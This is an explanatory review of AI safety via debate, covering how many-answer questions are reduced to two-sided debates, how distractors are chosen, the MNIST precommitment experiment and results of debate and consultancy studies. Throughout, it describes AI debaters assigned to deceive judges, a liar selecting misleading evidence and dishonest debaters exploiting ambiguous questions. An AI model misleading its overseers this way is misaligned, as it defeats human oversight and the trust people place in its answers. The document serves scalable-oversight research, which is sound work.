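# Reducing multiple-choice and open-ended questions to two-sided AI debate

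## Why a question with many answers must be made two-sided

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising an AI model that knows more than whoever is checking it. Two models argue opposing positions, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict to decide whether to trust an answer or to reward the models during training.

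AI debate has two sides, but most questions have more than two possible answers. To debate such a question, researchers first have to turn it into a two-sided contest or a series of them. Computer scientists call converting one problem into another a reduction. Researchers can choose from several reductions, and what a win proves depends on which one they use.

### The debate game

Debate is meant to address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work the supervisor can't check unaided. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of New York University and Anthropic gave the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. A model might combine more of the literature than any chemist could, but a tentative answer that nobody can verify is of little use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual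 training method, relies on people rating a model's outputs. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful.

Debate is meant to help the rater. In Irving and colleagues' version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) set each debater's reward to its share of eight independent votes from a weaker judge model, so a debater with six votes received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change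 the best strategies.

Debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that in the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program has chosen a good move, but if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

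The arguing is meant to improve the answer that the model states at the start, so once training has finished, the developer can skip the arguing and use that answer.

Researchers use "debate" both for models arguing before a judge and for a group of models that discuss a problem among themselves and then vote, to answer more accurately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two, and only debate before a judge matters here.

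### Consultancy, and who picks the sides

Experimenters remove the opponent to find out what it contributes. Michael and colleagues called the resulting setup consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert of unknown honesty talks to a rater who can't check its claims. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate.

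*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) makes a finer comparison, between debate and "double consultancy". In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each of the two answers, but neither advocate sees what the other wrote. Since the judge gets both sides either way, any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the advocates refuting each other.

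In most of these experiments, each model must defend the answer it is assigned, even if it would choose a different one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote a true and a false statement for each topic and gave one to each debater. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose what to argue for, partly to avoid training a model to deceive on instruction. They still assigned an honest player and a liar in their own experiment, reasoning that if the honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy and a model free to choose would learn it.

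Researchers disagree about whether to let models choose which answer to defend. When an audience member pressed him on this, Bowman replied that if a person asks to argue for something, we can usually assume they believe it, but that we shouldn't assume this of a language model. He compared this to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. Roger's post *Open consultancy* argues instead that even an AI with hidden aims can safely pick its answer, provided that training pushes it to produce the most convincing answer and justification it can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a compromise called "open debate", in which one debater argues for its preferred answer and the other must oppose it.

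Assigning sides is easy when a question comes with two prepared options, but an open-ended question may have none, so someone or something must first come up with them. Bowman expected that debates over such questions would have to give the models more leeway in choosing which claim to defend.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, distinguish it from a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks that debater's answer. Only judge accuracy requires an answer key to compute.

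Proposal accuracy is how often the answer a model proposes is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. It can differ widely from judge accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and the judge accepts 45 of the right answers and rejects 45 of the wrong ones. The judge checks the answers well, with 90% accuracy, even though the model's proposal accuracy is only 50%.

A developer who wants to use debate for training needs both a reliable judge and a model that gives better answers, and the judge is a means to getting that model. Elasky and colleagues and the 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues both have a model write its own solutions, and they report judge accuracy and proposal accuracy separately. When the researcher supplies one right answer and one wrong one, there is no proposal accuracy to measure, because no model proposed an answer.

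### Why two sides

Giving each of four possible answers its own debater could make the game harder to solve. Irving and colleagues raised this concern when they considered games with more players, in a variant of debate where a new pair of agents speaks at each step. Their argument uses games small enough to write out as a table of strategies and payoffs. Solving such a game with two players and zero-sum payoffs is in the complexity class P, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with their size. With more than two players, the problem needs the larger class PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

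Keeping the payoffs zero-sum doesn't remove the difficulty of a game with more than two players. Any two-player game whose payoffs don't cancel can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no moves and absorbs the difference, but the game is exactly as hard as before. Larger games also lose a practical benefit of two-player zero-sum games, in which each side has a strategy that guarantees it a certain result against any opponent. Four debaters have no such guarantee, since three of them might do well by all attacking the fourth.

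A debate in English is very different from a small table, so the analogy shouldn't carry too much weight. In 2018, Irving and colleagues also judged that the most impressive results from training models against each other had come from zero-sum self-play in games such as Go and chess. They added that a many-player version of debate might turn out to be stronger if someone solved the difficulties of training and judging it.

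Having only two sides also makes it easy to match the debaters in skill. A debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent can't expose, and using the same model weights for both sides mostly avoids this problem.

The other main advantage of two-sided AI debate is that a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas human competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. The debate can therefore follow a single line of dispute and ignore everything the debaters agree on.

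Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many primes lie below some huge number, which has an astronomical number of possible answers. Alice states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to a half she got wrong. They repeat this with the half he chose until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. This takes about thirty rounds for a range of a billion. Bob can therefore challenge Alice's total without giving one of his own or making the judge count the primes.

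The judge in that example decides only whether Alice's claim stands. Likewise, the paper's main theorem is that, with perfect play and a suitable judge with limited computing power, debate can settle any yes-or-no question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence fit this format less well, because refuting one piece proves little. The suggested fix is for debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated that confidence.

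The judge learns less from a refutation when a question has several possible answers. Showing that B is wrong establishes A only if one of the two must be correct. If C and D are also possible, the judge learns only that B is wrong. If such a question is reduced to a debate between two specific answers, they may both be wrong, in which case neither debater is defending the truth but the judge still picks a winner.

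### Kinds of question and five reductions

How much a question must be reduced depends on its form. "Should we interview Eve?", asked with her résumé attached, is a yes-or-no question, so it already has two sides. A multiple-choice question comes with a short list of answers, usually with exactly one right answer. QuALITY, the dataset behind much of the early debate research, pairs long stories with four-option comprehension questions, while the judge in Bowman's slides answers a two-choice question.

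Open-ended questions have no list of answers to choose from. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is a request for a hundred-page summary of how effective quantitative easing has been. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes data-analysis projects with some unstated requirements and many decisions that have several plausible choices. Such a task can have many acceptable answers, or answers that are mostly right but wrong in one place.

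The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions two basic ways to set debaters against each other. They can argue yes and no about one answer, or they can argue for different answers. As long as B is definite enough to be right or wrong, one side of "Is B correct?" is always true, whereas "B or C?" may have no true side because both answers could be wrong.

Five reductions build on these two forms:

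- The experimenter keeps the correct answer and one wrong option, called a distractor, and discards the rest.
- Each debater names an answer of its own before the argument starts, as in Irving and colleagues' question about where to go on vacation.
- One debater defends a particular answer and the other argues that the truth is something else, without having to say what.
- A model first generates an answer in a separate stage, and a critic then assesses or attacks it before the judge.
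- Candidate answers meet in pairs, the loser of each debate drops out, and the last one left is the result.

### A question with four answers

A small example with invented numbers makes it possible to compare these on equal terms.

A question has a correct answer, A, and three wrong ones, B, C and D. The judge's inclination toward each has a strength: 9 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. When two answers meet, the chance that X beats Y is X's strength divided by the sum of the two:

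P(X beats Y) = strength of X / (strength of X + strength of Y)

A therefore beats B with probability 9/15, or 60%. The other pairings follow in the same way.

| | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| B | – | 67% | 86% |
| C | – | – | 75% |

Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo system from chess, which puts the chance that player 1 beats player 2 at 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. This is the same as the formula used here if strength is defined as 10^(E/400), except that the strengths here belong to answers rather than debaters. On the Elo scale, A leads B by about 70 points and D by about 380.

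If the judge instead chooses among all four answers at once, in proportion to their strengths, A wins with probability 9/19, or about 47%. This assumes that the odds between A and B stay at 9 to 6 whatever else is on the list, which may not hold for a real judge. For instance, two nearly identical wrong answers could split the judge's support and leave A better off than the formula predicts.

The same judge, with the same inclinations, thus picks the correct answer 47% of the time from the full list, 60% of the time against B and 90% of the time against D. If the debate is between B and C, the judge will pick B two times in three, but will always be wrong because neither answer is correct.

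## Keeping the correct answer and one wrong option

Most debate experiments make a multiple-choice question two-sided by keeping only the correct option and one wrong one, then giving each debater one of the two to defend. The experimenters can do this because they already know the answers. In the example with four answers, they might keep A and B, and the judge would never hear about C or D.

Experimenters also have to decide which wrong option to keep. Some have relied on annotators' opinions, and others have picked one at random. Where a dataset had no suitable wrong answers, researchers have generated them with a model or written them by hand.

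### QuALITY and its best distractor

Nearly all the early studies use QuALITY's four-option questions about long stories, usually science fiction. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, so the judge depends on their arguments and on the short passages they quote. In most studies, software checks that the quotes appear in the story. Because the stories are fictional, general knowledge rarely helps the judge.

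Two groups of annotators answered each question in QuALITY. One group had only 45 seconds with the text, and the other had unlimited time. The hard subset, QuALITY-HARD, contains the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong. Michael and colleagues narrowed it further to questions that every untimed reader got right.

The unhurried readers also marked the "best distractor", the wrong option they found most plausible. Michael and colleagues kept the wrong option that got this label most often. Most of their questions had only three unhurried readers and the rest had five, so very few votes can decide which option is kept. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes the label slightly differently, as a combination of the unhurried readers' opinions and the hurried readers' mistakes.

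Khan and colleagues used the best distractor because models trained to be honest often give up when they have to defend something false, and may even concede to their opponent. A long story usually contains some passage that seems to support a plausible wrong answer, so the model has something to cite. The choice of distractor also affects how often the judge is right.

### From human debaters to trained models

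The first experiments, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), showed no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people who knew a text were asked to write one convincing argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading these arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counterarguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

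Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates between skilled people. Twelve of their nineteen participants came from New York University's debate team, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers didn't test unaided judges separately, but they asked judges for their odds before each debate. These were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so the judges started out close to guessing.

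When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The good score for AI consultancy is therefore weak evidence of how consultancy would work with a model that can lie well.

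Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 to produce winning arguments, and trained a judge alongside it using the correct answers. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so the setup was closer to double consultancy than to a full debate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two options, scored about 67% throughout, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The wording of the questions and options must therefore have revealed the answer fairly often.

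Khan and colleagues had the first clear success with AI debaters. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters wrote sixteen versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% under the same conditions. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between model judges with no help and one with the full story.

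It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from arguing. In another test, the judge did better when it saw only quotes than when it saw both quotes and arguments, and did worst with arguments alone. An unaided judge gets no quotes, so part of debate's lead over it comes from the judge seeing passages of the story. Consultancy is a fairer comparison because the consultant can quote too.

The last of these QuALITY studies, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates against copies of itself. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model fine-tuned to treat both answers as equally likely at the start. Before this fine-tuning, it had agreed with a consultant 72% of the time. Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to be more persuasive brought no such improvement. Double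 consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage therefore seems to come from reading a case for both answers, and a smaller part from the rebuttals.

### Nine datasets and their wrong options

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried the same reduction on nine datasets, taking 128 questions from each. For multiple-choice datasets, they generally kept the correct answer and a random wrong one, but several datasets needed a different approach.

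| Dataset | Questions | Where the wrong option comes from |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | Khan and colleagues' two-option questions, with the best distractor |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The question already has two options |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | A random wrong option |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | A random wrong option |
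| GPQA, in two versions | Very hard science questions | A random wrong option |
| MMMU | College questions with images | A random wrong option |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics | A model-written program that gives the wrong result |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | The correct reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped |

For GSM8KQA, a model wrote 32 programs to solve each problem, and the researchers kept one that produced the right number and one that didn't. In PrOntoQA, the wrong option is a chain of reasoning with its statements negated. Defending that is very different from defending a tempting misreading of a story. One version of GPQA gives the debaters, but not the judge, an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the debater with the wrong answer has to find its evidence in a text written to support its opponent.

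Debate beat consultancy on all nine datasets, though Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When only the debaters had the source text, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than unaided. A judge that read the text itself did better than one relying on debate.

On the text-only datasets where the judge and debaters had the same information, the results were much less encouraging. A GPT-3.5 judge did somewhat better with debate than without it, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debaters' model. Similarly, Khan and colleagues had found that when GPT-4 both debated and judged, debate did worse than simpler ways of questioning the model on nine of ten benchmarks, all except TruthfulQA.

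Debate helped most when the debaters could show the judge information it hadn't seen, and helped little when they could only reason about information the judge already had.

### Newer studies

All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Two newer studies keep the two-option format but change what the judge believes before the debate.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) worried that judges might simply trust a capable model. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and its own answer was correct for exactly three of the four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. Everyone then chatted freely with the model before giving a final answer,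 so this wasn't a full debate.

Participants scored 55% on their own. After the chat, those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by always copying its answer. An exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which is where oversight matters most. However, those who read both arguments gave somewhat less accurate final probabilities overall.

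Earlier experiments couldn't have detected this problem because their consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always deferred to the consultant would score 50%, so deferring was obviously a bad strategy. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers scores 75%, which is hard to beat, even though deferring catches none of the model's mistakes.

Carro and colleagues published the most recent study in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements by hand about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each false statement fits a broader misconception. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was only about exploratory research. They recruited judges so that about half held the misconception, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5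 debate each pair of statements.

Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy under consultancy didn't improve, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. These results are good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and it is well below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached. One possible reason for the gap is that these debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

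Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. When the researchers did not alter the judges' beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, a change just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had more opportunities to confuse them than to help them.

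The table compares the studies. "Unaided" answers are the ones judges gave without seeing any arguments or, in the 2026 study, the ones the same judges gave before reading the debate.

| Study | Options | Judge | Unaided | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn (2022) | QuALITY, preselected wrong option | People | – | No benefit | – |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns (2022) | QuALITY, one wrong option | People | Similar to debate | No benefit | – |
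| Michael and colleagues, human debaters (2023) | QuALITY, best distractor | People | Near 50%, by stated odds | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters (2023) | QuALITY, best distractor | People | Near 50%, by stated odds | 78% | 80% |
| Radhakrishnan (2023) | QuALITY, best distractor | Claude 2 | About 67% | 73% to 78% over training | – |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | QuALITY, best distractor | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 76% | 54% |
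| Khan and colleagues (2024) | QuALITY, best distractor | People | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* (2024) | QuALITY, best distractor | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | – | Up 4 points with training | No such rise |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Nine datasets | Four models | Varies | Mostly better if the text is hidden, otherwise mixed | Worse than debate |
| Recchia and colleagues (2025) | Law, medicine and Lojban | People | 55% | 73% (both arguments, then chat) | 69% (chat only) |
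| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Handwritten true and false statements | People | 41% | 58% | 51% before, 49% after |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Handwritten true and false statements | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 84% before, 77% after |

### What the judge gets for free

This reduction makes the judge's task easier before the debate starts, most obviously by raising the expected score from guessing from 25% to 50%. Picking one of four equally likely answers takes two bits of information, and the experimenter supplies one of them by removing two wrong answers.

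For a rough estimate of how much this can raise a score, suppose a judge knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The judge will score k + (1 − k)/2 with two options and k + (1 − k)/4 with four. Khan and colleagues' score of 76% would then mean k is 52%, and the same judge would score only 64% with four options.

Radhakrishnan pointed out that in a debate with four options, the judge would also see four arguments and probably learn much more about the story. He guessed that accuracy would be lower with four options but that the lead over some unaided baselines would be larger.

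The judge also knows that exactly one of the two options is correct. Radhakrishnan's instructions to the judge said this and explained that the wrong option was the most plausible distractor. The judge can therefore accept A just because the case for B has failed, which someone asking a real question usually can't do.

Judges can even base their decision on how the question was written. Michael and colleagues told their judges to find the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. They acknowledge that when a question was ambiguous or contained a mistake, the debate became one about what the writer had in mind. Real users mean something particular by their questions, so Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may need to ask users what they mean before committing to an answer. Kenton and colleagues studied twelve debates on TruthfulQA that their strongest judge got wrong.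 In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had successfully interpreted it in its own favour.

The correct answer is always one of the two options, so coverage, the probability that at least one candidate answer is correct, is 100%. If the candidates came from a less reliable source that included the correct answer only 70% of the time, a judge who recognised it in 84% of the cases where it was present would be right only 59% of the time overall. In the 30% of cases without the correct answer, both sides would be wrong, which none of these experiments is designed to test.

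### Why it needs an answer key

The procedure can't be used on a question that nobody knows the answer to, because the experimenter has to know which option is right in order to delete only wrong ones. An experimenter who already knows the right option doesn't need a debate to find it.

Deleting options at random doesn't solve this. Four options make six pairs, and only three include the correct answer, so it is kept half the time. A judge who guesses between the two remaining options is therefore right 25% of the time, the same as when guessing among all four. In the earlier example, the judge would pick A 37.5% of the time on average across the six pairs, which is worse than its 47% from the full list.

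The researchers used the answer key to choose what the models debated, which guaranteed that one side in every debate was defending the truth. This dependence is easy to miss because some of the studies describe their methods as working without an answer key. Khan and colleagues present their results as encouraging for alignment "in the absence of ground truth", and *Training Language Models to Win Debates* stresses that its gains didn't require correct answers as a training signal. This is true of the rewards, which depend only on what the judge finds convincing.

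Labelled questions can still be useful for training a judge. Radhakrishnan proposed training one on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and testing whether it could judge debates on a new task. If this worked, the judge wouldn't need an answer key for the new questions, but someone would still have to come up with the two answers to be debated.

### What it can measure

This reduction is meant to isolate whether arguments help a judge tell a true answer from a false one. Every judge faces the same two options, with or without a debate, so any difference in accuracy must come from what the judge reads. If the models proposed their own answers, a better result might only mean that they knew more. Assigning the sides also gives researchers as many cases where a consultant is wrong as where it is right. A model that chose its own side and was usually correct would provide few examples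 of the mistakes oversight is supposed to catch.

Researchers can also run each debate twice with the sides swapped. Khan and colleagues did this to separate a debater's skill from the advantage of defending the easier answer.

The format is especially suited to testing the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because in every debate one side defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more skilled. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the correct side, but on their wider range of datasets it didn't clearly grow with skill.

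## How the choice of the wrong answer changes judge accuracy

In the example with four answers, the judge picks A 60% of the time against B, 75% against C and 90% against D. An experimenter who always uses the most tempting distractor will measure 60% accuracy, while one who picks a distractor at random will measure 75% on average. The judge and the question are the same in both cases, so if one study reports higher accuracy than another, the only reason may be that its wrong answers were easier to reject.

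### Four ways to choose it

Drawing the distractor at random measures the judge's accuracy against a typical wrong answer, but what counts as typical depends on which wrong answers the question writer listed. If the writer had added an absurd fifth option that the judge picks A over 99% of the time, the average accuracy would rise to 81% with no change in the judge.

Experimenters who rely on annotators' ratings are trying to keep the most tempting wrong option. This works only if the annotators and the judge find the same options tempting. If the annotators rate C above B, the experimenters will keep C, and the judge will score 75% instead of 60%.

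A debater can also choose the wrong answer it thinks is most likely to persuade the judge. If it predicts the judge well, it will pick B, and on an open-ended question it can consider far more answers than any list would contain. The correct answer then has to beat every wrong answer the debater might find. It could win 99% of debates against random wrong answers and still lose when the debater picks one that persuades the judge.

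Finally, the debater can leave its answer open and change it during the argument. If the judge chooses among all four answers at the end, and any choice except A counts as a win for the wrong side, A wins only 47% of the time. A debater could lower this further by switching to whichever wrong answer looks strongest. Precommitment prevents this switching by making each debater name its answer before the argument starts and stick to it.

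### The MNIST experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues measured the effect of precommitment with a game using MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. They trained it on pixels picked at random from the digit's strokes, and it named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six. They then froze the judge because training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels during the game, and debate is meant for situations where nobody has them.

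Two debaters saw the whole image. The honest one argued for the correct digit and the liar for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, who saw four or six in total. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the liar could pick pixels that would mislead the judge.

The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from programs that play Go, instead of training the debaters. Before each move, the search explored 10,000 continuations of the game, ran the judge on the resulting pixels, and chose the move it had explored most. Because the search had access to the actual judge, the results approximate what near-perfect debaters could achieve, and trained debaters might do worse.

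With precommitment, the judge compared only its scores for the two named digits. The researchers played nine games for each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted a win for the liar if it won any of the nine. Without precommitment, the judge picked from all ten digits, and the liar won if the pick was wrong.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
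|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | – | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | – | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | – | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | – | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment added 25.5 percentage points to judge accuracy in the four-pixel game and 14.5 in the six-pixel game. It let the honest debater choose different pixels for each lie, instead of having to reveal pixels that made the correct digit beat all nine wrong ones at once. The pixels that best show that a 4 isn't a 7 may do nothing to show that it isn't a 9. Being able to choose pixels for a specific lie matters most when few can be revealed, which would explain why precommitment helped more in the four-pixel game.

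Precommitment also made the order of play less important. Moving second is an advantage in this game, and it was worth 14 to 17 points to the honest debater without precommitment but only about 3 with it.

Crediting the liar with its best result out of nine lets it win by luck, because the search is partly random. If the honest debater blundered in 1% of games, it would get through all nine without a blunder only 91% of the time. To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater scored slightly lower, at 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

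The worst-case results also put bounds on how often a random lie would have won. In the six-pixel game, the liar won on 11.1% of images. On each of those images, between one and all nine of the possible lies worked. A liar who named a random wrong digit would therefore have won between 1.2% and 11.1% of the time, and the honest debater between 88.9% and 98.8%. With the same judge and debaters, choosing the lie differently could have changed the honest debater's score by up to about ten percentage points.

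### How much of the gain comes from having two answers

Some of the rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% would have come from narrowing the judge's options rather than from the debate itself. The judge chose among ten digits on its own, but between only two in a debate with precommitment.

If we again assume that a judge either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 59.4% with ten options would become roughly 77% with two, and 48.2% would become roughly 71%. Debate would then add roughly 12 points with six pixels and 14 with four, instead of the 29.5 and 37 points implied by the table.

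This estimate probably understates the benefit of debate, because it assumes the remaining wrong digit is no more tempting than any other. The liar in the experiment used its best lie, and an unaided judge would score lower against that lie than against a random one. The fairest comparison would have been the judge's accuracy when it saw random pixels and had to choose between the correct digit and a single named lie, but Irving and colleagues didn't report this.

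The results without precommitment avoid this problem, since the judge chose among ten digits both with and without debate. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. These gains still depend partly on the judge seeing selected pixels, half of them chosen by a debater trying to help the judge.

### The lies that worked

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. In debates with precommitment, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9.

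Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels belonging to the digit, not the black background. An 8 covers much of the same area as a 5, so most of the pixels in a 5 are also consistent with an 8. The honest debater could have refuted the lie by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rule didn't allow it.

The best lie in a debate therefore depends on what evidence the honest debater can produce, as well as on what the judge already tends to get wrong. If this also holds for debates in language, experimenters can't reliably find the hardest distractor by looking at the mistakes unaided judges make.

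### The missing experiment with language models

We found no study of debate between language models that changes only the wrong answer and keeps the questions fixed. Studies that used different wrong answers also used different questions, judges or debaters, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong answer. For example, Kenton and colleagues used the best distractor as the wrong answer only for QuALITY, so any difference in judge accuracy between QuALITY and their other datasets could also come from the subject matter.

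Researchers could easily measure this effect, because each QuALITY question has three wrong options. The same models could debate the correct answer against each wrong option in turn. Researchers could then report judge accuracy for each option, along with the average over all three and the accuracy against the hardest one.

The closest evidence comes from human debaters. Parrish and colleagues kept a wrong option if at least three of five hurried readers chose it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole story rated it the best distractor. About half of their questions met both criteria. They compared how often judges, who had 90 seconds with the story, answered correctly in each group.

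| What the judge saw | Option that misled hurried readers only | Option rated best by full readers only | Option that met both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotes | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Judges were least accurate when the wrong answer was one that only the full readers had picked out. When judges had just the story, they scored 7.7 points lower against these answers than against those that misled only hurried readers. The gap was 3.5 points when they also had quotes and arguments. Since the gap didn't grow when judges read arguments, Parrish and colleagues doubt that the answers picked out by full readers were easier to argue for.

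They had expected the opposite result for judges who saw only the story, because those judges were themselves hurried readers. They offer no firm explanation. Chance may account for part of the result, since an option that fooled three people out of five might fool far fewer in a larger group. The groups also contain different questions, so the figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the distractors.

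### What makes a wrong answer tempting

People who write tests face a similar problem, since a wrong option that nobody picks doesn't help separate students who know the answer from those who don't. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026), a paper on predicting how hard test questions are, rates the wrong options in mathematics questions on a five-point scale. The lowest rating is for options that are nonsensical or unrelated to the question, and the highest is for those that could result from a subtle error or a very common misconception. The paper uses these ratings as one of its predictors of the whole question's difficulty.

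*FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents a dataset for modelling how students learn, describes the least popular wrong answers in similar terms. They typically match no coherent misconception, and may be implausible numbers or in the wrong format. A judge can reject such an answer without hearing any argument. Choosing the wrong answer at random will sometimes select one of these, which raises judge accuracy both with and without debate.

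At the other extreme, a distractor can be more tempting than the truth. This was the case for the human judges whom Carro and colleagues recruited, who were right only 41.3% of the time before the debate. In the example with four answers, giving B a strength of 13 instead of 6 would have roughly the same effect. The judge would then do worse than a coin toss, leaving many more errors for debate to correct.

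*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models wrote mathematically valid distractors (wrong answers) but often failed to predict common student errors. One remedy is to generate many distractors and rank them with a model trained to predict which ones students will choose. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) uses a ranker that compares two distractors at a time.

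Generated distractors can be very effective when models, rather than people, answer the questions. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark on social reasoning in early childhood, includes 896 questions that each have one wrong option written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. Seventeen models gave 7,645 wrong answers to these questions. They chose the expert's option in 22.1% of those answers and each generated option in about 39%, compared with 33.3% for an even split. The expert's share was about the same for Qwen models (21.0%) as for others (22.9%), so the generated options also worked on models outside the Qwen family.

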